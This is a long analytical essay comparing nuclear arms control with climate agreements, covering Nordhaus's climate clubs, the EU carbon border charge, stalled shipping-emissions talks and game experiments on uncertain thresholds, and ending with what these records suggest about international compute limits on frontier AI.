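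The ten countries of the climate model can illustrate this. Suppose the first country to abate gains 5 for itself, the second 4.6, and so on down to 1.4 for the tenth. Abating costs 4.5 at first. If the cost never changes, only two countries act. If it falls by 0.25 each time a country acts, four do. If it falls by 0.5 each time, all ten act without needing a treaty. Whether action by a few enthusiasts spreads to the rest thus depends on how fast costs fall.

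Sceptics reply that countries pledge what they were going to do anyway. By UNEP's figures, meeting every pledge would lower warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies, so the pledges require little more than governments are already doing. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea in a laboratory game in which groups set a target, made pledges and then contributed real money to avoid a shared loss. Letting players review one another's pledges affected their pledges more than their contributions.

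India's record fits both views. In 2015 it pledged that 40 percent of its generating capacity would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. It reached that target in 2021, raised it to 50 percent, and reached the new one in 2025. A sceptic would say that the targets were too easy. Hale could answer that solar power became cheap faster than India expected, and that India raised its target when this happened, as his theory predicts.

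The sceptics' claim that governments pledge only what they already intended to do does not hold for every country. If it did, countries would mostly keep their pledges, but IIASA reports that they are not on track for their 2030 targets. Some pledges evidently go beyond current policy. But an ambitious pledge does no more for the atmosphere than an easy one unless the country keeps it.

Hale's argument works best for electricity and cars, where mass production brings costs down. Cheap solar panels, for example, may persuade India to cut emissions. The argument is weaker for cement, aviation and cattle, where the clean alternatives remain expensive or scarce. It is weakest for countries that depend on selling oil and gas, such as Saudi Arabia, because cheaper clean energy reduces what they earn and gives them more reason to resist emissions cuts.

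## Trade penalties for countries that do not cut emissions

A country loses little by leaving the Paris Agreement or missing its pledge. A trade penalty would increase that loss by taxing the exports of countries that do less than others. The Montreal Protocol's members used a ban on trade in CFCs for the same purpose, and some economists want a similar penalty for carbon dioxide.

### Nordhaus's climate club

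Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Each member could reach it through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus prefers this to taxing the carbon in each product because most of a country's emissions do not come from making exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon tax on those exports would hardly affect its coal power stations.

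He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining raises its own national income. He tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Regions that join with no tariff | Regions that join with a tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 0 | All 15 at 2% or more |
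| $25 | 18% | 0 | 9 at 1%, all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | 0 | About 3 at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | 0 | About 4 at 9%, never all 15 |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. In the model, quadrupling the price from $25 to $100 quadruples the cut in emissions and raises the cost of that cut about 16 times. But the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before, so most regions would rather pay it than join.

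In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other rich countries have formed a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. It would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if members put a 4 percent tariff on imports from non-members. Most of the shift comes from the $36.7 billion the United States would gain as a member by taxing those imports, and the other $15.6 billion comes from the harm the tariff would do to it if it stayed out.

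These results depend on non-members not retaliating. Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to let members impose the tariff and bar non-members from responding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because countries keep their tariffs low only as long as others do the same. If non-members can retaliate, members lose trade too, and a country may want to join only when many others already have.

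Nordhaus also assumes that governments care only about national income, but the domestic politics behind Kyoto and Paris give good reason to doubt this. He presents the results as an extended example rather than a draft treaty, and warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage a trading system that took decades to build.

### A trade penalty in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when players can retaliate. They recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in groups of five. In each round, a student could keep 5 tokens or contribute them, which gave each of the five players 2 tokens. A student always earned 3 more tokens by keeping them, but the group did best if everyone contributed. The tokens were worth real money, and the instructions did not mention trade or climate.

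After five rounds, each group voted on whether to link contributions to trade. Under the link, any two students who made opposite choices lost their trade with each other, and each lost 1 token in some groups and 3 in others. With the 3-token loss, a student earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did, but with the 1-token loss, only if all four did. The groups voted three more times, with five rounds after each vote.

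The study also compared two voting rules. One let a single vote impose the link on the whole group. The other required three votes out of five when the loss was large and four when it was small, and those who voted for the link had to contribute. Each row of the table covers 20 groups.

| Votes needed | Loss per broken trade link | Groups that linked after first vote | Groups that linked after last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last five rounds | Contributions in other groups, last five rounds |
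|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 tokens | 80% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| Three | 3 tokens | 50% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| One | 1 token | 100% | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Four | 1 token | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Before the first vote, students contributed 40 to 46 percent of the time. Linking usually raised this rate a great deal, but the groups chose whether to link, and the more cooperative ones may have been more likely to choose it.

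When one vote was enough, groups tried the link sooner but were more likely to fail. With the smaller loss, the students' average earnings fell from 11.3 tokens a round before the first vote to 10.8 just after it, because many lost trade without getting everyone to contribute. Groups rarely recovered from failure. Groups that needed a majority took longer to adopt the link, but nearly everyone contributed after that.

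The experiment's results therefore support a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did. The experiment leaves out the differences in size and wealth that make real countries harder to coordinate. It also assumes that trade continues normally when a group does not link trade to emissions cuts, so it cannot show how much a failed attempt might damage trade more widely.

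### How the EU charges for carbon at its border

Without waiting for a majority, the European Union began in January 2026 to apply a charge called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the charge depends on the emissions from making each product and applies to both clean and dirty countries.

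European factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but they still receive many permits free. The EU therefore charges importers only for emissions above a similar free allowance, and deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home:

charge = (emissions − free allowance) × EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad

The table's example is a tonne of iron powder from China, whose production is assumed to have emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to the Luxembourg government's *CBAM certificates and price*, the benchmark for this product is 1.288 tonnes, based on the cleanest tenth of European plants. In 2026 the importer can deduct 97.5 percent of the benchmark, but the deduction falls to zero by 2034. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives the carbon price for the first quarter of 2026 as €75.36 per tonne. The table uses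 that price for both years and assumes that the producer has paid €6 in China.

| | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 2.00 tonnes | 2.00 tonnes |
| Free allowance | 1.26 tonnes | 0 |
| Emissions charged for | 0.74 tonnes | 2.00 tonnes |
| Cost at the EU carbon price | €56 | €151 |
| Charge after deducting €6 paid in China | €50 | €145 |

Since customs officers can't check a product's emissions by inspecting it, the EU makes the importer prove them. An importer without verified figures has to use default values, which for most products include a mark-up. This gives clean producers a reason to share their emissions data.

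The EU will start selling the certificates for 2026 imports in February 2027, so importers have not yet paid anything. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products from 2028, with an "emergency brake" for price spikes, according to Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026).

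### Carbon prices, protests and threats

A government whose exporters face the charge can put its own price on carbon and keep the money that would otherwise go to Europe. In November 2026 the EU set out which foreign carbon prices it will deduct. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that these include the prices in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and Britain. The price must apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports, so a country can't qualify by taxing only what it sells to the EU. Permits that a government gives away do not count.

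Turkey is the clearest case of a country responding to the EU's carbon border charge. It sells about 40 percent of its exports to the EU, and in 2025 it passed a law creating a carbon market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and India has been setting up a market, but both had other reasons to do so. South Korea and Britain had carbon markets before the EU adopted the charge in 2023. Britain also plans its own border charge from 2027. In *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*, Silva (2026) expects it to cost importers much less than the EU's.

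Other responses were hostile. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India's commerce minister threatened to retaliate. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed the charge without their agreement. Trade was a major point of dispute at the COP30 climate conference in 2025, where governments called for talks on such measures, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

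India's position shows that a government can protest against the charge while preparing for it. This makes Nordhaus's view that carbon duties "do little to induce participation" look somewhat too pessimistic. But passing a carbon pricing law is an easy first step, and the charge will have achieved much more if these countries stop giving away most permits for free.

### Is the charge fair to poorer countries?

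Developing countries argue that the EU is making them pay a rich region's carbon price, although they did less to cause climate change and have less money to replace old factories. They also think the charge limits their ability to industrialise. Earlier treaties were more lenient toward poorer countries. The ozone treaty gave them a ten-year delay and a fund, and Kyoto did not cap their emissions.

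The EU replies that the charge makes foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. Without the charge, European factories could lose business to dirtier competitors abroad, and emissions would move there instead of falling. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report adds that countries with cheap renewable power could gain an advantage in the European market if they can raise the money to invest.

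The EU's argument that it treats every tonne equally is a good answer to the accusation that it is protecting its own industry, but not to the complaint about who should bear the cost. Poorer countries still carry a burden that earlier treaties spared them. The EU could meet much of this objection by exempting the poorest countries or spending the revenue on cleaner factories there. Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries from his club until they became richer.

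### The shipping charge and American threats

Ships produce around 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft charge on these emissions by 63 votes to 16. Ships would have to meet two limits on emissions per unit of energy used, one stricter than the other. Owners would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for those above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

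Such a rule should be fairly easy to enforce because ships have to enter ports. Barrett and Dannenberg note that an earlier treaty spread safer oil tankers around the world partly because coastal countries could turn away tankers that did not comply.

Before the October 2025 vote on adopting the charge, the United States threatened countries that supported it with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49.

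The talks resumed in London on 30 November 2026, eight days after the COP31 climate conference ended without its main agreement. The IMO had reserved the last day for a possible adoption vote but reassigned it to ordinary negotiations (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). The secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

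On 4 December the members approved an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes it as weaker in several ways. It starts with a single limit that would later split into two, but it doesn't set the date of the split or how strict the limits would be. Companies could also meet their targets by investing in cleaner shipping projects and keeping the returns, an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiations on the new text are due to begin in April 2027.

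Most countries still supported the original design, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states. The American threats probably contributed to its failure, but they were not the only cause. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose it, and Dominguez also mentioned changes of government and unexpected conflicts.

### Penalties can also break up a club

Any large importer can use trade penalties, including one that wants to stop a climate agreement. In the ten-country model with a trade ban, suppose nine countries have joined and a large one stays out. Each member gets 3.5 and would get nothing if it left. If the outsider threatens to impose a penalty of 4 on every member that stays, each would do better by leaving. If they all believe the threat, the outsider can break up the agreement without imposing the penalty.

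Penalties also work less well against large economies. In Nordhaus's example, a 4 percent tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year, but only about 0.1 percent of its 2011 national income. A government that strongly opposed climate policy could easily accept that loss. In April 2025 the United States announced a tariff of at least 10 percent, the highest rate Nordhaus tested, on imports from most countries.

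A large economy can also bargain for exceptions. After the United States complained about the border charge's effect on smaller American firms, the EU promised to seek more flexibility in applying it as part of a trade deal in August 2025. Turkey depends far more on European customers, so it has less bargaining power. But it produces only about 1 percent of the world's emissions, while China and the United States together produce about 40 percent. A club that included China could put much more pressure on the United States, but China opposes the EU's charge.

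## Which was harder, and in what respect

States have limited some weapons and some gases but failed to limit others, so neither field was harder in every way. The first table shows, for seven cases, who had to agree and why a state might cheat. It leaves out trade penalties, which are one way to enforce limits.

| Agreement | States that had to agree | Who gains from one state's restraint | What a cheater gains, and how fast |
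|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian strategic limits | Two | Mainly the rival | A small edge at first; a large one takes months or years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The great powers and any state able to build a bomb | Neighbours and great powers | A first bomb, possibly within months |
| Biological weapons ban | Any state with suitable laboratories | Possible targets | A weapon of doubtful use, over years |
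| Chemical weapons ban | Any state with a chemical industry | Possible targets | A weapon against troops or civilians, fairly quickly |
| Montreal Protocol | At first 11, with two-thirds of consumption | Everyone | Slightly cheaper products, at once |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions | Everyone | The cost of the cuts, at once |
| Paris Agreement | Nearly all, by consensus | Everyone | The cost of the cuts, at once |

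The second table shows how other states could discover and punish cheating, and what became of each agreement.

| Agreement | How others detect cheating | What punishes it | Depth | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian strategic limits | Satellites, later also inspectors | The rival's own build-up | Shallow in 1972, deeper by 1991 | Last caps expired in February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors and spies | Sanctions, lost protection, sometimes bombing | Deep for a few, shallow for most | Nine nuclear-armed states; one member left |
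| Biological weapons ban | Defectors and spies | Exposure | Shallow for most | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Chemical weapons ban | Inspectors | Lost votes, sometimes airstrikes | Deep for states with stockpiles | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria hid some |
| Montreal Protocol | Air samples and trade records | Trade ban on outsiders | Shallow for the United States at first, deeper for others | 99.5% of the gases phased out |
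| Kyoto Protocol | Emissions reports and fuel statistics | A deduction from the next cap | Shallow for the former Soviet bloc, deep for Canada | Remaining members complied; Canada left |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions reports and fuel statistics | Nothing | Shallow so far | Almost universal, but pledges are too weak for 2°C |

The cases differ as much within each field as between the two. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, resembles the chemical weapons ban more than it resembles Kyoto, because the protocol and the ban both cover products from a limited number of factories. Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein's comparison of Montreal with Kyoto played down the differences between ozone loss and climate change. Comparing warheads with carbon dioxide is more likely to lead to the same mistake, which is a reason to consider each kind of difficulty separately.

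### Getting states to agree

Two countries own 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. According to Hodgkinson's *What can climate talks learn from the fight against nuclear weapons?* (2015), a deal covering about 70 percent of emissions would need six parties: China, the United States, the EU, India, Russia and Brazil. That is more than two but far fewer than the 195 in the Paris Agreement, so the number of countries is only part of the problem.

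The other part of the difficulty is domestic. Governments own their nuclear weapons and can order officers to dismantle them, while emissions come from almost every business and household. Ruth Greenspan Bell and Barry Blechman call this the biggest difference between the two problems in the Wilson Center's *Global Warming Experts Should Think More About the Cold War* (2012). A government that accepts a deep emissions limit has to win over or outvote the people who would pay for it.

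But having few parties does not guarantee agreement. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs, but only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements of all kinds since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

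Governments also find it easier to start talking about emissions. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, pointed out in *Global Warming Up; Arms Control Down* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) that Chinese, Indian and Pakistani officials discussed climate risks with one another but not nuclear risks. Two governments took nine years to negotiate START I, whereas Kyoto's caps came five years after the climate convention. Deep, binding limits are probably harder to agree on for emissions than for nuclear weapons, but states are more willing to sign some kind of emissions agreement.

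### Checking compliance

Weapons limits are usually harder to check than emissions limits because a small measurement error can be dangerous. Estimates of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry may be off by 8 percent, and no government feels threatened by that. At a large plutonium plant, an error of 1 percent could hide enough material for ten bombs.

Inspecting weapons also poses a bigger risk to a country's security than inspecting power stations, which may have commercial secrets but few that could help an enemy win a war. Coe and Vaynman find that worry about this risk played a role in virtually every superpower negotiation of the Cold War, and that most of the resulting agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself. According to minutes that Vaynman quotes, US Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues in 1988 that they would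 have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections to be against the effect on America's own security.

Both fields have exceptions. In the 1920s the British Admiralty could count foreign battleships more reliably than most governments can now measure the methane leaking from their gas wells. Biological weapons are the hardest to verify, since inspectors could see everything in a laboratory and still not know what it was for.

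Emissions may also be easier to check because countries face no penalty for missing their Paris targets and so have little reason to lie. If large trade penalties depended on the figures, governments and companies would have more to gain from falsifying them, and their trading partners would demand better proof, as the EU already does under its border charge.

### Responding to a cheat

The United States can answer new Russian missiles with its own, but France gains nothing by burning more coal when Canada misses an emissions target. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist whom Downs and colleagues quote, notes that answering one violation with another "cannot be specifically targeted". Such retaliation harms countries that have kept their promises and may hardly affect the one that broke its own.

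Downs and colleagues reply that a punishment need not resemble the offence, as long as the offender loses at least as much as it gained. Their example is world trade rules. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization replaced this system in 1995 and made approval automatic unless every member objected. Governments accepted this stronger enforcement at the same time as deeper cuts in trade barriers, which suggests that the two go together. But the stronger system was hard to sustain. The United States blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. A country that lost a case could then stall the ruling again by appealing.

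States that can retaliate against arms control violations do not always do so. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (2026) criticizes Washington for usually being reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019.

The United States and Russia kept limits on their long-range forces for most of 54 years, while Kyoto's caps were legally in force for only one full period, from 2008 to 2012. This is probably partly because each nuclear power could answer a violation with one of its own. The threat of retaliation cannot preserve a treaty that both governments have stopped valuing, as the end of New START showed. The Montreal Protocol is the main exception among emissions agreements. It has a credible trade ban, and no country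 has left it.

### Doing enough

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, but many arms controllers still consider it a success. *The Purposes of Arms Control* helps explain why by distinguishing three aims of such treaties. Some people want disarmament, meaning fewer weapons and weaker military lobbies. Others mainly want stability. They would remove weapons that tempt a country to strike first but keep those that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, so they may be content to leave thousands of warheads in place. A third group wants to hold back a dangerous rival while preserving its own side's advantage. One treaty can serve all three aims, as the ABM Treaty did.

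Unlike a ceiling on warheads, a ceiling on carbon dioxide emissions is not enough unless it is close to zero. If two rivals cut their arsenals from 2,000 warheads each to 1,000 and stop there, each faces 1,000 warheads in every later year. If the world cuts carbon dioxide emissions from 40 billion tonnes a year to 20 billion and stops there, it still emits 200 billion tonnes every decade, and the planet keeps warming. The World Resources Institute's *Building International Climate Cooperation* therefore calls for a near-zero-carbon economy by 2050.

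By this measure, emissions limits are much harder, but partly because governments have set an easier goal for weapons. If the goal were to end the danger of nuclear war, arms control would also fall far short. The last steps would be especially hard to verify. Ten hidden warheads make little difference beside an arsenal of 1,550, but in a world that had otherwise disarmed they would give their owner a nuclear monopoly. The last tonnes of carbon dioxide may be the most expensive to cut, but a hidden tonne would do no more harm then than it does now.

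### Borrowing from one field for the other

Krepon likened the Paris Agreement to SALT I, which slowed the growth of arsenals before later treaties cut them. He expected carbon cuts to be even harder than arms reductions. The comparison fits in that both agreements mostly let states do what they were already planning. It is weaker legally, because SALT I set binding limits and Paris does not.

The number of warheads in the world kept rising for 14 years after SALT I, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty to cut their long-range arsenals until 19 years after it. On the same schedule, counted from the Paris Agreement in 2015, emissions would peak in 2029 and a treaty requiring deep cuts would follow in 2034. The comparison shows that a slow start need not mean failure, though it is not a forecast. The delay would do more harm with emissions than it did with warheads,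 because each year of high emissions adds to later warming.

Others think the comparison did harm. In *The Wrong Trousers*, the policy scholars Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner argue that Kyoto failed partly because its designers were quick to borrow from treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons. Mongabay's *Kyoto Protocol is fatally flawed; replacement needed* (2007) quotes them as calling those problems "relatively simple" compared with climate change. They are right about the scale, since acid rain came mainly from power stations and companies could replace a small set of ozone-depleting gases. But they attribute the nuclear cuts to an agreed timetable of verifiable reductions, when treaties can directly account for only a minority of the fall in warheads. Kyoto's designers also left out the ozone treaty's trade ban, so their mistake may have been borrowing too little.

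Hodgkinson draws the more hopeful lesson that a few large emitters could make a deal among themselves. The example is the 2014 joint announcement by the United States and China, which then produced 42 percent of the world's emissions. The announcement helped prepare the way for Paris, but the American target was not binding, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2017. A small group can agree more easily than a large one, but its deal depends more on the outcome of each member's next election.

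Bell and Blechman would break the climate problem into parts, as governments did with nuclear weapons. Early talks at the United Nations aimed at "general and complete disarmament" and achieved little. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not yet verify one. The arms race continued, but people were exposed to much less radioactive fallout. *A Course Adjustment for Climate Talks*, a longer version of their argument in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that a comprehensive test ban took another 33 years to complete.

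The Kigali Amendment, which covers a single group of gases, supports their advice. The test ban is also a good precedent because fallout, like carbon dioxide, crosses borders. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the ban was still worthwhile because the two superpowers had carried out most of the tests.

Partial limits can also move a problem elsewhere. The nuclear powers went on testing underground, and after SALT I the superpowers competed by putting more warheads on each missile. A limit on one country's steelworks may likewise move production abroad. Weapons negotiators also sometimes face the same obstacles as climate negotiators. By 2012, Pakistan had for 12 years used a consensus rule to block talks on banning the production of bomb material.

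Bell, in *International Buckshot*, also expected verification to become stricter as countries came to trust one another, which had happened when the superpowers moved from satellites to inspectors. That trend has since reversed, and no American or Russian inspector has counted the other side's warheads since 2020.

In *Way Out of the Arms Control Pandemic*, Kolbin (2022) proposes modelling nuclear arms control on the Kyoto Protocol. Just as Kyoto measured every gas in carbon dioxide equivalent, Kolbin would rate each arsenal by its "Nuclear Winter Potential", an estimate of how much its explosive power could cool the climate. Governments would set a worldwide limit low enough to rule out a nuclear winter even if every weapon exploded, and divide it equally among the nine nuclear-armed states. If the safe total were 90 units, each state could have 10. A state with 40 would have to eliminate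 the extra 30, buy quotas for them, or pay a fine that would support climate projects.

Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but it matters who holds a warhead. If Pakistan sold five units to India, the total would not change, but Pakistan would be less safe. The scheme would also require every nuclear-armed state to reveal the number and power of its warheads, and to accept a fine that nobody could force it to pay. Kolbin's idea of joint projects has a better precedent, since the United States helped pay for disarmament in Russia in the 1990s. The proposal also rightly takes into account that a large nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it, a point arms treaties tend to neglect.

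### Why the record may mislead

A good compliance record may only mean that a treaty required little, as Downs and colleagues warned in their comparison with school orchestras. SALT II, for example, would have let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985, and the total number of weapons by 50 to 70 percent, so a government could have complied fully while greatly enlarging its arsenal.

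Downs and colleagues consider START I deeper because it cut delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. They are unsure how much deeper, since the Soviet Union collapsed and nobody knows what it would have built without the treaty. They judged the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing research that countries were already willing to make most of the cuts. That judgement is more accurate for the United States in 1987 than for India.

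In their view, a treaty's violations are more informative than compliance with it because they show where a limit constrained a country. They call the Washington naval treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Vague wording could not explain why two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, or why a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent.

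The other obstacle is that states choose which limits to attempt. Suppose there are 100 possible limits on weapons and 100 on emissions. In each field, 30 are easy and would succeed 90 percent of the time, while 70 are hard and would succeed 20 percent of the time. If arms negotiators attempt 27 easy limits and 3 hard ones, 83 percent succeed. If climate negotiators attempt all 100, 41 percent succeed. Weapons then look twice as easy to limit as emissions, although the two are equally hard.

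Arms negotiators seem to have started with what was easier to limit. The naval powers limited battleships but gave up on limiting armies, and the superpowers began with missiles that satellites could count. The climate convention instead covered nearly all greenhouse gases in nearly all countries. The surviving arms treaties therefore probably make weapons look easier to limit than they are. But some easy cases are also missing from the treaty record because, as Vaynman notes, states confident of each other's restraint may never write it down.

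### Does fear produce agreement?

Hodgkinson attributes the success of arms control partly to fear. People could see missiles on parade and watch films about nuclear war, while climate change felt less immediate. Bell and Blechman compare nuclear weapons to a wolf at the door and climate change to termites in the foundations. They wonder whether storms and droughts might spur climate talks as the Cuban missile crisis spurred arms control.

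In theory, a looming catastrophe could make cooperation much easier. If countries knew exactly how much pollution would cause it, each would have a strong reason to do its part as long as the others did theirs. Nature would in effect enforce the agreement, as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten students €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

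A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6, so paying it to avoid a €15 loss was worthwhile if the others paid too. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew how large the loss would be.

With a range of 100 chips, each additional expensive chip lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. This is worth 15 cents to each of the ten students, on top of the usual 5 cents. Together they gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the student who buys it gains only 20 cents, which explains the collapse.

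*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then compared several ranges. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

| Where the threshold might be | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
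|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Depends on reaching 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Fear of a catastrophe still had some effect when its threshold was uncertain. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, groups contributed 49 chips on average when there was no catastrophe to avoid and 77 when there was one with an uncertain threshold. The students facing the uncertain threshold gave about half of what they had pledged. Countries may be behaving similarly under the Paris Agreement, where many are not on track to meet their own targets.

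Scientists might be able to locate a climate threshold more precisely as it approached. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this would come too late. The experiment put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40, which they could keep or contribute toward a group threshold over ten rounds. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

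| What groups knew about the threshold | Average contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

A precise warning seems to help even when it comes late, but with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. Only 20 percent of the groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

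These experiments test the incentive to avoid a loss rather than fear, since losing €15 is not very frightening. They also give everyone equal wealth and an equal stake. Still, they suggest that making climate change more frightening would not be enough, because nobody knows exactly where its worst thresholds are.

Nuclear war has no known threshold either, and the history of arms control fits the fear theory only loosely. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But in 1964, while the crisis was still fresh, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic forces, and they did not agree on one until satellites had improved. On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, one of the films Hodgkinson mentions. Three days later Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because American missiles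 were arriving in Europe. The INF Treaty came four years later, under a new Soviet leader who was willing to admit inspectors. Both governments feared nuclear war, which gave them a reason to negotiate, but they also had a reason to arm because they feared each other.

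## What the two records show about limits on advanced AI

Companies train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, by running thousands of specialised chips in large data centres for months. Some researchers want states to cap the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train one system, because they fear future systems could help terrorists make weapons or could escape human control. Others doubt that states could agree on such a cap or check compliance. Both groups draw on the history of earlier treaties.

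### Warheads or carbon dioxide?

Most of the comparisons are with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear weapons for lessons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the hopeful case that an extreme danger can lead even rivals to cooperate, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before and could do so for military AI, but that the present tools of arms control are not ready.

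Both technologies also depend on scarce inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips that few companies can make. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A deal between those two governments could therefore cover most of the problem, much as SALT I did.

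Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium, but no comparable technical feature separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A system that helps chemists find medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent. Companies also lead AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two. Once a company publishes a model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

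These objections make AI look more like carbon dioxide. Its benefits reach much of the economy, so a limit would hurt many firms and workers, and people still dispute how large the harm from AI will be. Baker and colleagues quote American legislators who worried that strict rules would mean "ceding ground to China". Senators used almost the same argument against the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Such domestic resistance does not depend on how many countries have to agree, and it is one reason to expect that AI talks could go the way climate talks have.

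Shared fear is a weaker reason to expect limits on advanced AI than the nuclear comparison suggests. It did not produce a missile freeze in 1964, and the threshold experiments suggest that a shared danger reliably leads to cooperation only when people know quite precisely what would trigger it. Nobody knows at what point an AI system would become uncontrollable.

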